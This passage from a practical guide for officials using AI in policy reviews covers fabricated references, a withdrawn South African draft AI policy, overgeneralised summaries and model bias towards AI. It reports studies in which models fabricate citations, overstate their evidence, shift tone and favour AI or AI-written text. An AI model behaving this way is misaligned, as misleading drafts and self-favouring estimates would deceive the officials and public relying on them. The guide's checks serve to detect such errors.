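Giving a model a search tool may replace invented citations with real ones that don't support the claim. Suppose an official asks for evidence that licensing has reduced cyberattacks, and no such study exists. A model working from memory might invent one, while a model with a search tool might cite a real paper about licensing in another industry, or one about cyberattacks that never mentions licensing. The second error is harder to catch because the link works and the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues describe real citations that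 don't support the claim as both more common than invented ones and harder to detect.

Search tools also make it easier for a model to inherit errors from secondary sources, because news stories and summaries are often free to read, while the original study may be behind a paywall. A search on AI policy may first return ten articles that all repeat one consultancy's figure, and a model could present them as ten separate sources.

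### How common false references are

In early tests, researchers asked models to suggest references and counted how many were real. Zhao and colleagues report that fabrication rates in experiments from 2023 to 2025, including Walters and Wilder's 2023 test of ChatGPT, ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%. These rates are now mainly of historical interest because the models are out of date and the tests did not include an author who might have caught fabricated references before publication.

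Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to estimate how many were false. They searched for each title in two large scholarly indexes and then, if necessary, in Google Scholar. Some real references have no match, for example because the title is garbled or no index covers the journal. The researchers therefore took the rate of unmatched references before language models became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. This let them estimate the number of fake references across the whole literature without deciding whether any particular one was fake.

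By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references in arXiv, 0.21% in the biology preprint server bioRxiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. It was much higher, at 1.91%, in SSRN, which holds working papers in law, the social sciences and the humanities. A team reviewing AI policy would find much of its material there. Across the four collections, the researchers estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025.

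A second audit found far fewer fake references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a study in *The Lancet* by researchers at Columbia University, who also used PubMed Central. Of 97.1 million references from January 2023 to February 2026, they judged 4,046 to be likely fakes, or about one in 24,000. The difference in periods can't explain the whole gap. The Columbia team tried to identify individual fabrications and separate them from formatting problems, a method that will miss doubtful cases. Zhao and colleagues counted every unexplained rise in unmatched titles, which could include some unrelated to AI. The true rate in biomedical journals is probably between the two.

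However, both audits found a steep rise. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the Columbia team found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch also mentions a *Nature* report that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references.

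The rise began in earnest in mid-2024, as search tools were spreading. This is consistent with search reducing fabrication, because the rate in published papers depends on how many authors use models and how many check the output, as well as how often the models invent something. If use grows quickly enough, the total will rise even while the models improve. A ministry therefore can't use the audits to judge how reliable a current tool is. To find out, the team would have to test the tool on its own subject.

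### How false references spread

Zhao and colleagues found that false references are usually spread across many papers, with only a few in each. The share of papers with at least one false reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection, while papers in which half or more of the references matched nothing remained rare. A reader can therefore check several references in a paper, find that they are all real, and still miss a false one.

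Peer review removes few false references. One study followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the false references remained in the published versions. Moderators at arXiv reject a disproportionate number of papers that contain false references, but an estimated 78.8% of the false references still get through. Reviewers and moderators mostly judge the argument and the methods, and few have time to look up 60 titles.

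Once a false reference is in a published paper, other authors may copy it from the bibliography. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even if it has no copy of the work, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. Their method accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently, so it would accept an invented work that enough authors had copied. A team therefore shouldn't treat a search result as proof that a study exists. Someone has to find the study itself, or at least its page on the publisher's site.

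Automatic checkers can also flag genuine references as false. In the first pass by Zhao and colleagues, 4.9% of references matched nothing, and most of those were non-academic sources or badly parsed titles. If the same share failed in a set of 1,000 references with arXiv's August 2025 rate of invented ones, a checker would flag about 49, of which only about four would be invented. Policy documents would probably produce even more false flags because they cite many laws, speeches and web pages. Links also stop working over time, and it would be unfair to accuse a writer of fabrication because of a dead link. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) separates sources that never existed from genuine ones that readers can no longer open.

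### South Africa's draft AI policy

The best-known case is the draft national AI policy that South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published on 10 April 2026, with two months for public comment. Cabinet had approved the draft for comment, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The 86-page draft had 67 references and proposed several new institutions, including an AI regulatory authority and an AI ombudsperson.

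According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems in the draft. The next day, the news site News24 reported that at least six of the references were fictitious. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* adds that the journals cited were real, and that the editors of three of them, including *AI & Society*, confirmed they had never published the articles.

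The department at first played this down, referring to "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy, according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*. On 26 April, Malatsi withdrew the draft. In his statement, which Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* reproduces in full, he said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) dates the formal notice to 12 June, two days after the comment period was due to end.

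Many people had a chance to notice. The department had worked on the policy since 2024 and produced many versions, and the draft then passed through internal review, the minister's office and Cabinet. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that Malatsi told a conference in September that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards. The headline of Whitehead's (2026) article from the same month, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, quoted the minister's explanation. Both remarks can be true, because a minister can argue over every paragraph of a policy without looking up a single reference. Each later reviewer could reasonably assume that someone earlier had checked the references.

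The exact role of AI in this case is not fully clear. At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, the department's director-general said that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. Asked about the root of the problem, she pointed to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the false references had come from that document, she would not confirm it because the investigation was still under way. ITWeb reported that committee members were dissatisfied with the presentation.

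Where the references came from affects which safeguards would have worked. If ChatGPT invented them while the officials were editing, a rule requiring staff to disclose AI use might have prompted someone to check. If they came from the Chilean document, officials who had never used AI could have copied them just as easily. Looking up all 67 titles would have caught the invented references in either case.

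Malatsi appointed seven outside experts to review the policy's positions, evidence and references, while the department remained responsible for drafting. In May, the department told parliament that it would publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. By late October, the plan was to take the draft to Cabinet by March 2027 and invite comments only afterwards, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). The public consultation will therefore resume at least eleven months after the withdrawal. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November the officials redrafting the policy told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them.

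### Other reports, and what is known about AI use

In several other cases, the evidence that AI caused the errors ranges from an admission to a suspicion. The consultancy Deloitte admitted using AI in two government reports. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes one of them, a 526-page health-care staffing plan for which the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly $1.6 million. The *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report drew on made-up papers for its cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with work they hadn't done. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of research citations.

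The other report reviewed the IT system behind Australia's welfare compliance rules. It cited papers that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The department that commissioned it learned of the errors from a journalist, who had heard from a welfare academic, and then asked Deloitte for an explanation. A revised version disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, which provides OpenAI's models.

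The September 2025 version of the report made "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", according to DEWR's page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). DEWR replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections. Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, or about 22%. Finance Department officials gave the refund amount at a Senate hearing, according to *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from the Australian Greens, whose senators had questioned them.

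Deloitte said in both cases that the errors did not affect its findings, as South Africa's department had also said of its own. This can be true, since a recommendation may rest on other evidence or on a political choice that needs no study. Fasken, a law firm, expected the direction of South Africa's policy to stay much the same because it followed a 2024 framework that is still in place. But if a conclusion still stands after every source cited for it is removed, it was based on something else, and the reader needs to know what. The defence is also weak for a cost-effectiveness analysis that drew on nonexistent papers.

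AI tools can leave traces in citations even when nobody admits using them. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, discusses a US government assessment of children's health that cited nonexistent studies. *The Washington Post* found that dozens of the assessment's footnotes contained a marker characteristic of citations generated by OpenAI's tools. The marker is good evidence that someone used such a tool to find sources, though it doesn't show who wrote the text.

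In other cases, AI use is only suspected. CISAC also mentions a threat report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which outside researchers counted 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492. The agency later corrected some of the links. An incorrect footnote may be a dead or mistyped link, so the 26 are not necessarily all invented sources. According to *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026), an investigation found that a 2025 paper on the benefits of AI by the consultancy KPMG was full of AI hallucinations.

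A US court case shows how much a false citation can matter when a law requires evidence. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services told organisations applying for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy that they had to teach "body literacy", or how a healthy body works. The notices cited seven articles in support. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) summarises a sworn statement by a plaintiffs' lawyer who looked them up. Two of the articles appeared to be invented. Three were attributed to real authors, but the journals cited had never published them. Their titles resembled those of real articles that the same authors had published elsewhere, but the real articles did not support the claims either. One was about infections among adults with several partners, while the department had cited it on adolescents' decisions. The plaintiffs did not challenge the other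 two citations.

Three of the seven citations thus had wrong details and also didn't support the claim. A hurried checker could have found the similar article and corrected the journal's name without noticing that the study doesn't support the sentence.

On 19 August, *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) granted the plaintiffs' request in part and barred the department from applying the policy, within limits set out in the judge's opinion, until a final ruling. The opinion, which Crosscheck quotes, calls such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". That is an inference from the pattern of errors, and the ruling didn't depend on it. Congress had reserved most of the money for programmes that rigorous evaluation had proved effective, and the department conceded in its notice that hardly any standards for teaching body literacy existed. The citations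 were false where the department most needed evidence. The same could easily happen in AI policy, because when a model is asked to support a claim that nobody has studied, there is no real reference for it to cite.

In every case where the discoverer is known, outsiders exposed the errors by checking after publication. They were journalists, academics, other researchers and an opposing lawyer. A ministry could have made the same checks beforehand, and most require no special expertise.

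### How many references to check

A reviewer who is short of time may prefer to check a sample. Suppose someone in the South African department had looked up 10 of the 67 references at random, and exactly six were false. The first false reference has a 57 in 67 chance of being outside the sample. If it is, the second has a 56 in 66 chance, and so on. The probability that the sample misses all six is therefore

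57/67 × 56/66 × 55/65 × 54/64 × 53/63 × 52/62 ≈ 0.36

The reviewer would have found nothing wrong 36% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false reference, the reviewer would have to look up 26 of the 67. A sample can show that a bibliography contains false references, but it can't be relied on to find them all. Even after checking 60 of the 67, the reviewer would have found all six only about half the time.

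By the same calculation, a random check of 30 of ENISA's 492 footnotes would miss all 26 errors about 19% of the time. Checking 53 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The US notices had so many bad citations that looking up two of the seven at random would have exposed a problem 95% of the time. A single false reference is the hardest to catch. A random sample of 10 from a bibliography of 67 would find it only 15% of the time, and it may be the reference that supports the main recommendation.

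Checking only a sample also saves little compared with the time South Africa lost, which was most of a year. At two minutes each, looking up all 67 references takes about two and a quarter hours, against 20 minutes for a sample of ten. The team should therefore check that every reference exists. Software can do the first pass, leaving a person to examine the references it can't match. Each lookup should confirm that the title, authors, year and publisher belong to the same work, and that any link or identifier leads to it, because an invented reference can carry the identifier of a real but unrelated paper.

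Checking that a source supports a claim takes longer than checking that the source exists. If it takes 20 minutes to find and read the relevant passage, checking 67 references takes more than 22 hours, and many of them only supply a definition or a date. The team can start with the claims that would change the recommendation if they were false. For example, it would check the source for "Licensing reduces serious incidents involving powerful models" before the source for "the EU calls these systems general-purpose AI models".

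If a claim supports a recommendation, someone other than the writer should check it against its source. They should read the results as well as the abstract, and trace any figure the source took from elsewhere to the study that produced it. Checking a random sample of the remaining claims is enough, provided that one serious mismatch leads to a full check.

Both checks are easier if the writer has to save a copy of every source and mark the passage that supports each important claim. A model can help find the passage, but a person should read it in context. A writer who can't produce a copy of a source should remove the reference and decide whether the sentence can stand without it.

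## Writing the summary and the policy brief

Once the team has checked its references, someone has to condense the review of licensing into a page or two for the minister. Framing bias can cause most of its harm at this stage, because every line of a brief can match its cited source and the brief can still lead the minister to believe something the review doesn't support.

### How a true finding becomes misleading

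Suppose the review includes a study, invented for this example, of a pilot licensing scheme in one country. The study followed 200 customer-service chatbots for six months after release. The makers of 100 had volunteered for a licence. Companies logged a serious incident for 12 of the licensed chatbots and 24 of the unlicensed ones, but customers complained to the regulator about both groups equally often. The licensed chatbots took a median of four months longer to reach the market.

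| Change | Faithful sentence | Slanted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A sample becomes a general truth | The licensed chatbots in the pilot had half as many logged incidents as the others. | Licensed AI is half as likely to cause incidents. |
| Past becomes present | Licensing delayed release by four months. | Licensing delays release by four months. |
| The hedge disappears | Licensing may have reduced incidents, but careful companies may also have been likelier to volunteer. | Licensing reduced incidents. |
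| One side goes first | The licensed chatbots had fewer logged incidents and came out four months later. | The licensed chatbots came out four months later, though they had fewer logged incidents. |
| Loaded words | Companies waited four months for approval. | Companies faced a four-month regulatory bottleneck. |
| Disagreement becomes consensus | Logged incidents were lower, but complaints were not. | The evidence points to fewer problems. |
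| A description becomes a recommendation | The licensed chatbots had fewer logged incidents. | Governments should consider licensing chatbots. |

The general claim about "licensed AI" is the most dangerous one for this minister, who wants to license powerful general-purpose models, because the pilot didn't include any. The delay occurred in a new scheme whose staff were still learning, but changing to the present tense makes it sound like a permanent feature of licensing. Without the hedge, the minister can't know that the two groups of companies may have differed from the start.

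In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) measured how such wording affects readers. A generic is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no "some" or "most", such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". The researchers worded 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine in three ways: as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might". They asked 432 people and two chatbots to rate them on five-point scales. For how widely the claims applied, respondents rated the past-tense versions an average of 0.36 points lower than the generics, and the hedged versions 0.30 points lower. Hedging also made a claim slightly less credible, while the past tense made it very slightly more so. Writers can therefore try the past tense first when they want to narrow a claim without making it sound weak.

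Laypeople interpreted generics (statements without a quantifier such as "some" or "most") more broadly than most of the scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them as broader still. A scientist who writes "licensing reduces incidents" may mean something narrower than a minister understands.

A strict checker would object to the missing hedge and the claim about all AI, but changes in order and vocabulary are harder to fault because both versions contain the same facts. "Bottleneck" implies that the delay served no purpose, whereas "safety check" would imply that it did. Merging the logs and the complaints into "the evidence" hides a disagreement between them that might matter a great deal, since licensed companies may have logged fewer of their incidents. A recommendation also requires a judgement about what four months of delay is worth, which the study can't supply.

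### Overgeneralised summaries of science

The best-known measurement of this problem is Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. Coders marked a text as generalised if its conclusions included a generic (an unquantified claim about a whole category), a present-tense generalisation or a recommendation. One study reported that a procedure for blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully", but DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

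Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of the full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which many readers will take as a ratio of percentages. If 40% of the expert summaries had such a conclusion, for example, those odds would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did, roughly twice the share.

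Asking models not to introduce inaccuracies made their summaries worse, nearly doubling the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion, as did 46 of DeepSeek's summaries with the plain request and 87 with the request for accuracy. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number fell from 31 to 24, and none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

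These figures describe wording, and the evidence may have justified some of the generalisations. The models are also obsolete, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on 2026 models. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest newer study. It defines smoothing as drawing a conclusion stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant, even though some of them support part of it. The method extracts a report's main conclusions and searches every cited document twice for each one, first for supporting evidence and then for anything that limits or contradicts it. A model then scores each conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more means materially overstated.

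All seven systems tested overstated their evidence. On the largest set of questions, the share of materially overstated conclusions was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Yet Sonnet 5 resisted the wrong hint in Xiao and Yu's experiment far better than Sol and Luna did. A model that resists a user's suggestion may still overstate its evidence, so a team has to test for both.

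Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. For the rest, both relied on search excerpts. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave each model the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that remained materially overstated.

| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
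| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions worked best when the model had the text it needed to follow them. For a policy brief, this means giving the model the whole review, including its limitations, instead of the abstract. The percentages are uncertain, because when the judge found a material overstatement, a human annotator agreed only 62% of the time. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, since the same judge scored them all.

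Asking the models which of two approaches was more promising also made them more likely to choose one and leave out the qualifications. A policy question such as "Does licensing or voluntary reporting work better?" can lead to the same mistake.

### Changes in tone and political lean

Summaries can also change how positive or negative a text sounds. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that models changed the sentiment of the original in 26.42% of cases and gave noticeably more weight to its opening in 10.12%. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found that models turned neutral passages negative and negative ones neutral in news interviews, and mostly toned down praise in product reviews. The models were mostly small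 or old, and neither kind of text resembles a research review, but the bias towards openings suggests an easy test, which is to reorder the review's sections and see whether the brief changes.

No study seems to have tested directly whether models lean politically when they summarise policy evidence. The largest test on news is reassuring. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,331 summaries of articles from 15 US outlets, produced by the AI features of three browsers. On average, 30.8% of ideologically slanted articles received neutral summaries, and only 2.6% of neutral articles received slanted ones. However, the browsers toned down 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans and 22.6% of those hostile to them. The researchers suggest that this difference may reflect how the articles expressed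 their stance, so it isn't clear evidence of a political preference.

The direction of any political lean seems to depend on the model. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles to summarise. Between 44% and 54% of the output from smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, while about 63% and 66% of the output from two Gemma-3 models leaned right. Adjusting every brief in the same direction therefore can't correct for bias across all models. A model's output may also be biased in favour of AI itself, which matters more for this minister than party-political bias.

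A neutral summary can misrepresent the evidence, for example by giving equal weight to ten good studies that find harm and one weak study that finds none. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a model than among those who had none. A consultation summary written with heavy use of a model could similarly make two groups with firm, opposing views look like one group with mild reservations.

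An AI-written summary could also leave out a whole group. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes this inclusion bias from misrepresenting what someone said. Checking each quotation would catch misrepresentation but wouldn't show that a group is missing.

### Whether slanted summaries change minds

Experiments show that AI-written summaries can slightly shift readers' opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 strike and a 1968 student protest, either from Wikipedia or in accurate summaries by GPT-4o, and then asked them about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Readers of the ordinary GPT-4o summaries gave answers 0.14 standard deviations more liberal than readers of Wikipedia did. When the researchers gave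 the summaries a liberal slant, the difference was 0.28. Wikipedia isn't a perfectly neutral baseline, but the experiment shows that two accurate accounts can leave readers with different opinions.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms. Both kinds moved attitudes in the direction of the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries about harms significantly changed support for policies, although the difference between their effects could be due to chance. Putting the summary at the top of the page strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on policy support.

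A shopping experiment by Alessa's team found a much larger effect. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 84% of people who read AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the original reviews. But the experiment had only 70 participants. The researchers had also picked examples in which the summary drastically changed the tone, so the result doesn't show the effect of a typical summary.

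None of these readers was a minister, and the summaries may influence officials less. Officials usually know more about their subject, and in Xu's experiment the summaries about benefits had more influence on people who were less familiar with the issue. But a minister may read only the brief, while Xu's participants could also see a whole page of other results.

### Model-written briefs and human ones

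People exaggerate too. In Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, 54% of the original abstracts already had a generalised conclusion. They also cite earlier research on exaggeration in press releases, and note that the *NEJM Journal Watch* writers are experts writing for experts, whereas a university press office has more reason to promote a finding. For example, the university's article on the shopping experiment begins "Customers are 32% more likely to buy a product". This is a present-tense claim about customers in general, but the evidence is what 70 people said they would do. The figure is also wrong, because the gap between 52% and 84% is 32 percentage points, which makes the second group about 62% more likely to buy.

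Few studies compare policy briefs directly. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models using 85 scientific papers whose authors had also published a policy brief on the same work. A review of examples with experts found that models left out core results and methods, invented numbers or causal claims, wrote in a style that was too technical or wordy, and made vague, poorly supported recommendations. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and further training on 639 examples let a fairly small one outperform the much larger GPT-4o, which suggests that some of the weakness came from a lack of training on the format.

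*Investigating the Use of LLMs for Evidence Briefings Generation in Software Engineering* (Marcelino, Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a fairer comparison but reports no results. Researchers would judge how faithful each one-page briefing is to the original article, and practitioners would judge its clarity and usefulness. Neither group would know whether a person or a model wrote the briefing. The plan covers only two topics.

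In medicine, models sometimes summarize better than people. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, describe a study in which ten physicians compared summaries of clinical texts by the best adapted models with summaries by experts. They rated the models' summaries as equal in 45% of cases and better in 36%. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* rated models' summaries of cancer research as 88.9% faithful and human ones as 61.6%. But the human summaries came from a different dataset and were for lay readers, so the gap may have little to do with who wrote them. Spitale and Germani also point out that the realistic alternative to a machine summary is often not reading the text at all.

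Readers may not be good judges of whether a model's editing has kept a summary accurate. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% preferred abstracts that a model had edited, compared with 27–28% for those written entirely by a person or by a model. An official who prefers the edited version knows that it reads well, but still has to check whether the editing removed a condition.

### Safeguards for the brief

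The team should begin with a fixed template for every finding that might influence the decision. The template requires the population, the comparison, the result and the certainty, in the past tense. For the pilot, it would produce something like this:

> Among 200 customer-service chatbots in one country, companies logged serious incidents for 12% of those with a voluntary licence and 24% of those without (difference 12 percentage points, 95% interval 1 to 23). Complaints did not differ between the two groups. The certainty that compulsory licences would reduce incidents involving powerful models is very low.

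The certainty rating comes from the team's GRADE assessment, and the model should not be allowed to reword it. The team should also decide the order in which benefits and costs appear before it knows the results. Wording based on a template takes more space than a claim such as "licensing halves incidents", so the team will have to cut other material.

Spitale and Germani offer a simple way to think about what to cut. They write the value of a summary of length *L* as

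V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L)

where *R* is how much of the source a reader can recover, *U* is whether the text is usable for the decision, and *C* is the attention it costs. Shortening a text lowers *C*, so its value rises at first. But once the text loses the conditions under which its claims hold, *U* collapses and the value goes with it. Nobody has measured these quantities for policy briefs, and the point of collapse depends on the reader's question. In practice, the team should cut background before conditions, and link each claim to the exact passage in the review. It should also put the population in the same sentence as the result. Someone will copy that sentence into a speech about frontier models, and a caveat in a separate box won't travel with it.

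Calibrated terms are words, such as "likely", that have a fixed meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, so "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The pilot would support low confidence at best, since there is one study and its two measures disagree. Research on AI policy rarely provides enough data to estimate a likelihood, and a team that can't defend a probability shouldn't use the word "likely". If the team does use it, they should give the number beside it, because a minister won't know the scale. A model used to polish the text may replace "likely" with "expected", so someone should check every calibrated term in the final draft against the review.

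The checker then compares the brief with the review claim by claim, putting each sentence next to the passage it summarises and looking for any change in population, tense, certainty or strength of wording. The checker must also go through the review for findings missing from the brief, because omissions leave no sentence to check. Suppose the review has six main findings in favour of licensing and six against, and the brief includes five of the first group and two of the second. Every sentence may be accurate, but the minister sees 83% of the main findings for licensing and only 33% of those against. The imbalance can be justified if the missing findings are weak, and the team should write down that reason.

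A model can do much of this work if its task is to find overclaiming. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the supporting and limiting evidence their method had extracted, and asked the models to revise their reports. Measured against an expert-written marking scheme, Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0. These gains were at least as large as when the models revised with the full documents. The marking scheme measured general quality, so this doesn't prove that overclaiming fell by the same amount. A person should still decide each flagged case, given how often the human annotator disagreed with the judge.

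Writing briefs from opposite standpoints can expose choices of content and wording that a comparison of sentences misses. The team gives a model the same review and template, and asks for one version for a minister who favours licensing and another for a minister who opposes it. Findings that appear in both versions probably belong in the final brief, and the team needs to decide whether to include those that appear in only one. Where the versions describe the same fact in different words, such as "safety check" and "bottleneck", the team can look for a neutral term.

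This safeguard seems to be untested. The closest thing to it is the separate search for contrary evidence by Singha Roy and colleagues. The team should keep the opposing brief for its own use and not give it to the minister as a fair alternative, because Balani and Panda found that a model asked to be harsh may cast doubt on a real effect. The team also shouldn't average the two versions, because the evidence may strongly favour one side.

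Finally, the team gives the brief to someone who doesn't know what the commissioner wants. From the brief alone, that reader writes down what the evidence shows, how certain it is and which systems it covers, then does the same after reading the review. If an answer changes, the brief misled the reader on that point. Asking whether the brief seems balanced is less useful, because a reader who hasn't seen the review can't know what is missing.

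A few blind readers will catch only large distortions. GPT-4o's ordinary summaries had an effect of 0.14 standard deviations in the experiment by Shu and colleagues. A team would need about 800 readers for each version of the brief (2 × (2.8/0.14)²) to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that size at the usual 5% significance level. No ministry will do that for a two-page document, so ministries have to look for the smaller distortions in the text itself.

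## When the evidence is about AI itself

The model that searches, extracts and drafts for the licensing review is the kind of product the minister wants to license, and its developer might have to apply for a licence. Researchers have begun to test whether language models favour AI, AI-written text or their own developers. Most of these tests involve advice on jobs, purchases or investments, so applying the results to a policy review requires some inference.

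### How models estimate the value of AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three tasks to 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The first task used 100 open-ended prompts asking for the five best investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually at the top. It was in nearly every list of study fields or start-ups, but in only 41% of the investment lists. Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists, so the researchers call this prominence rather than bias. All the prompts asked what was best or most promising now, and other research has found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

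For the second task, the researchers used US labour records to match 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs in the same year, occupation, state, industry and official wage level. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, a difference of 7.5 percentage points (95% interval 6.2 to 8.8). In 495 of the matched pairs, the researchers then swapped the job titles and changed nothing else. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, but recorded salaries were only 2.7% higher for the AI jobs, so the models overstated the ratio of AI to non-AI salaries by about 7.3% (1.102/1.027).

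These records give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for an occupation and area that employers report when they apply to hire foreign workers. Actual pay can be higher. If pay exceeds the standard rate by more in AI jobs than in other jobs, part of the models' apparent error reflects real differences in pay.

The third task avoids this problem. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a US programme awarded in a given year. The researchers compared AI programmes with similar programmes in neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity and computer science. Relative to the real counts, the estimates were 28% higher for the AI programmes (95% interval 13% to 46%). All 11 models' estimates were skewed towards AI in both the salary and the degree tasks.

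None of the models had search tools, their reasoning was off or at its minimum, and the researchers didn't ask for policy conclusions. A review team would normally use a stronger setup and give the model the studies. The results therefore matter most where a model fills a gap from memory. For example, an official might ask a model for the rough cost of a four-month licensing delay that no study has estimated. If the delay affects 1,000 jobs, valuing each at $110,000 a year instead of $100,000 raises the model's estimate from about $33 million to $37 million. Requiring a source for every figure in the brief would prevent this.

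### Why asking the model isn't enough

When an official asks a model whether it prefers AI to human judgement, the answer can depend on how they ask, as Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) found in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In mid-2024, they had eight models rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for 27 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 100. Every model rated the expert higher, by an average of 5 to 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from each, with one right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and asked them to bet $100 on the better predictor. Most of the models now favoured the algorithm, and they often bet on it even when the expert had the better record.

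When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment with six newer models in January 2026, the average trust ratings were close to even, but the models now rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse. Their bets mostly followed the track records, and the remaining lean towards algorithms could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

Trusting an algorithm to diagnose heart disease is different from favouring the AI industry, so these results don't contradict those on salaries and degrees. But they show that a team can't rely on a model's stated preferences, or on a test of an earlier version.

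### A preference for AI-written text

A model may also favour a study because of how its abstract is written. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed models two abstracts of the same scientific paper, one by its authors and one by a model, and asked which paper they would recommend for a literature review. When GPT-4 had written the second abstract, the models chose it 78% of the time, compared with 61% for human assistants. For product descriptions, the figures were 89% and 36%. The human figures come from only six assistants per type of text, and the models tested are now old.

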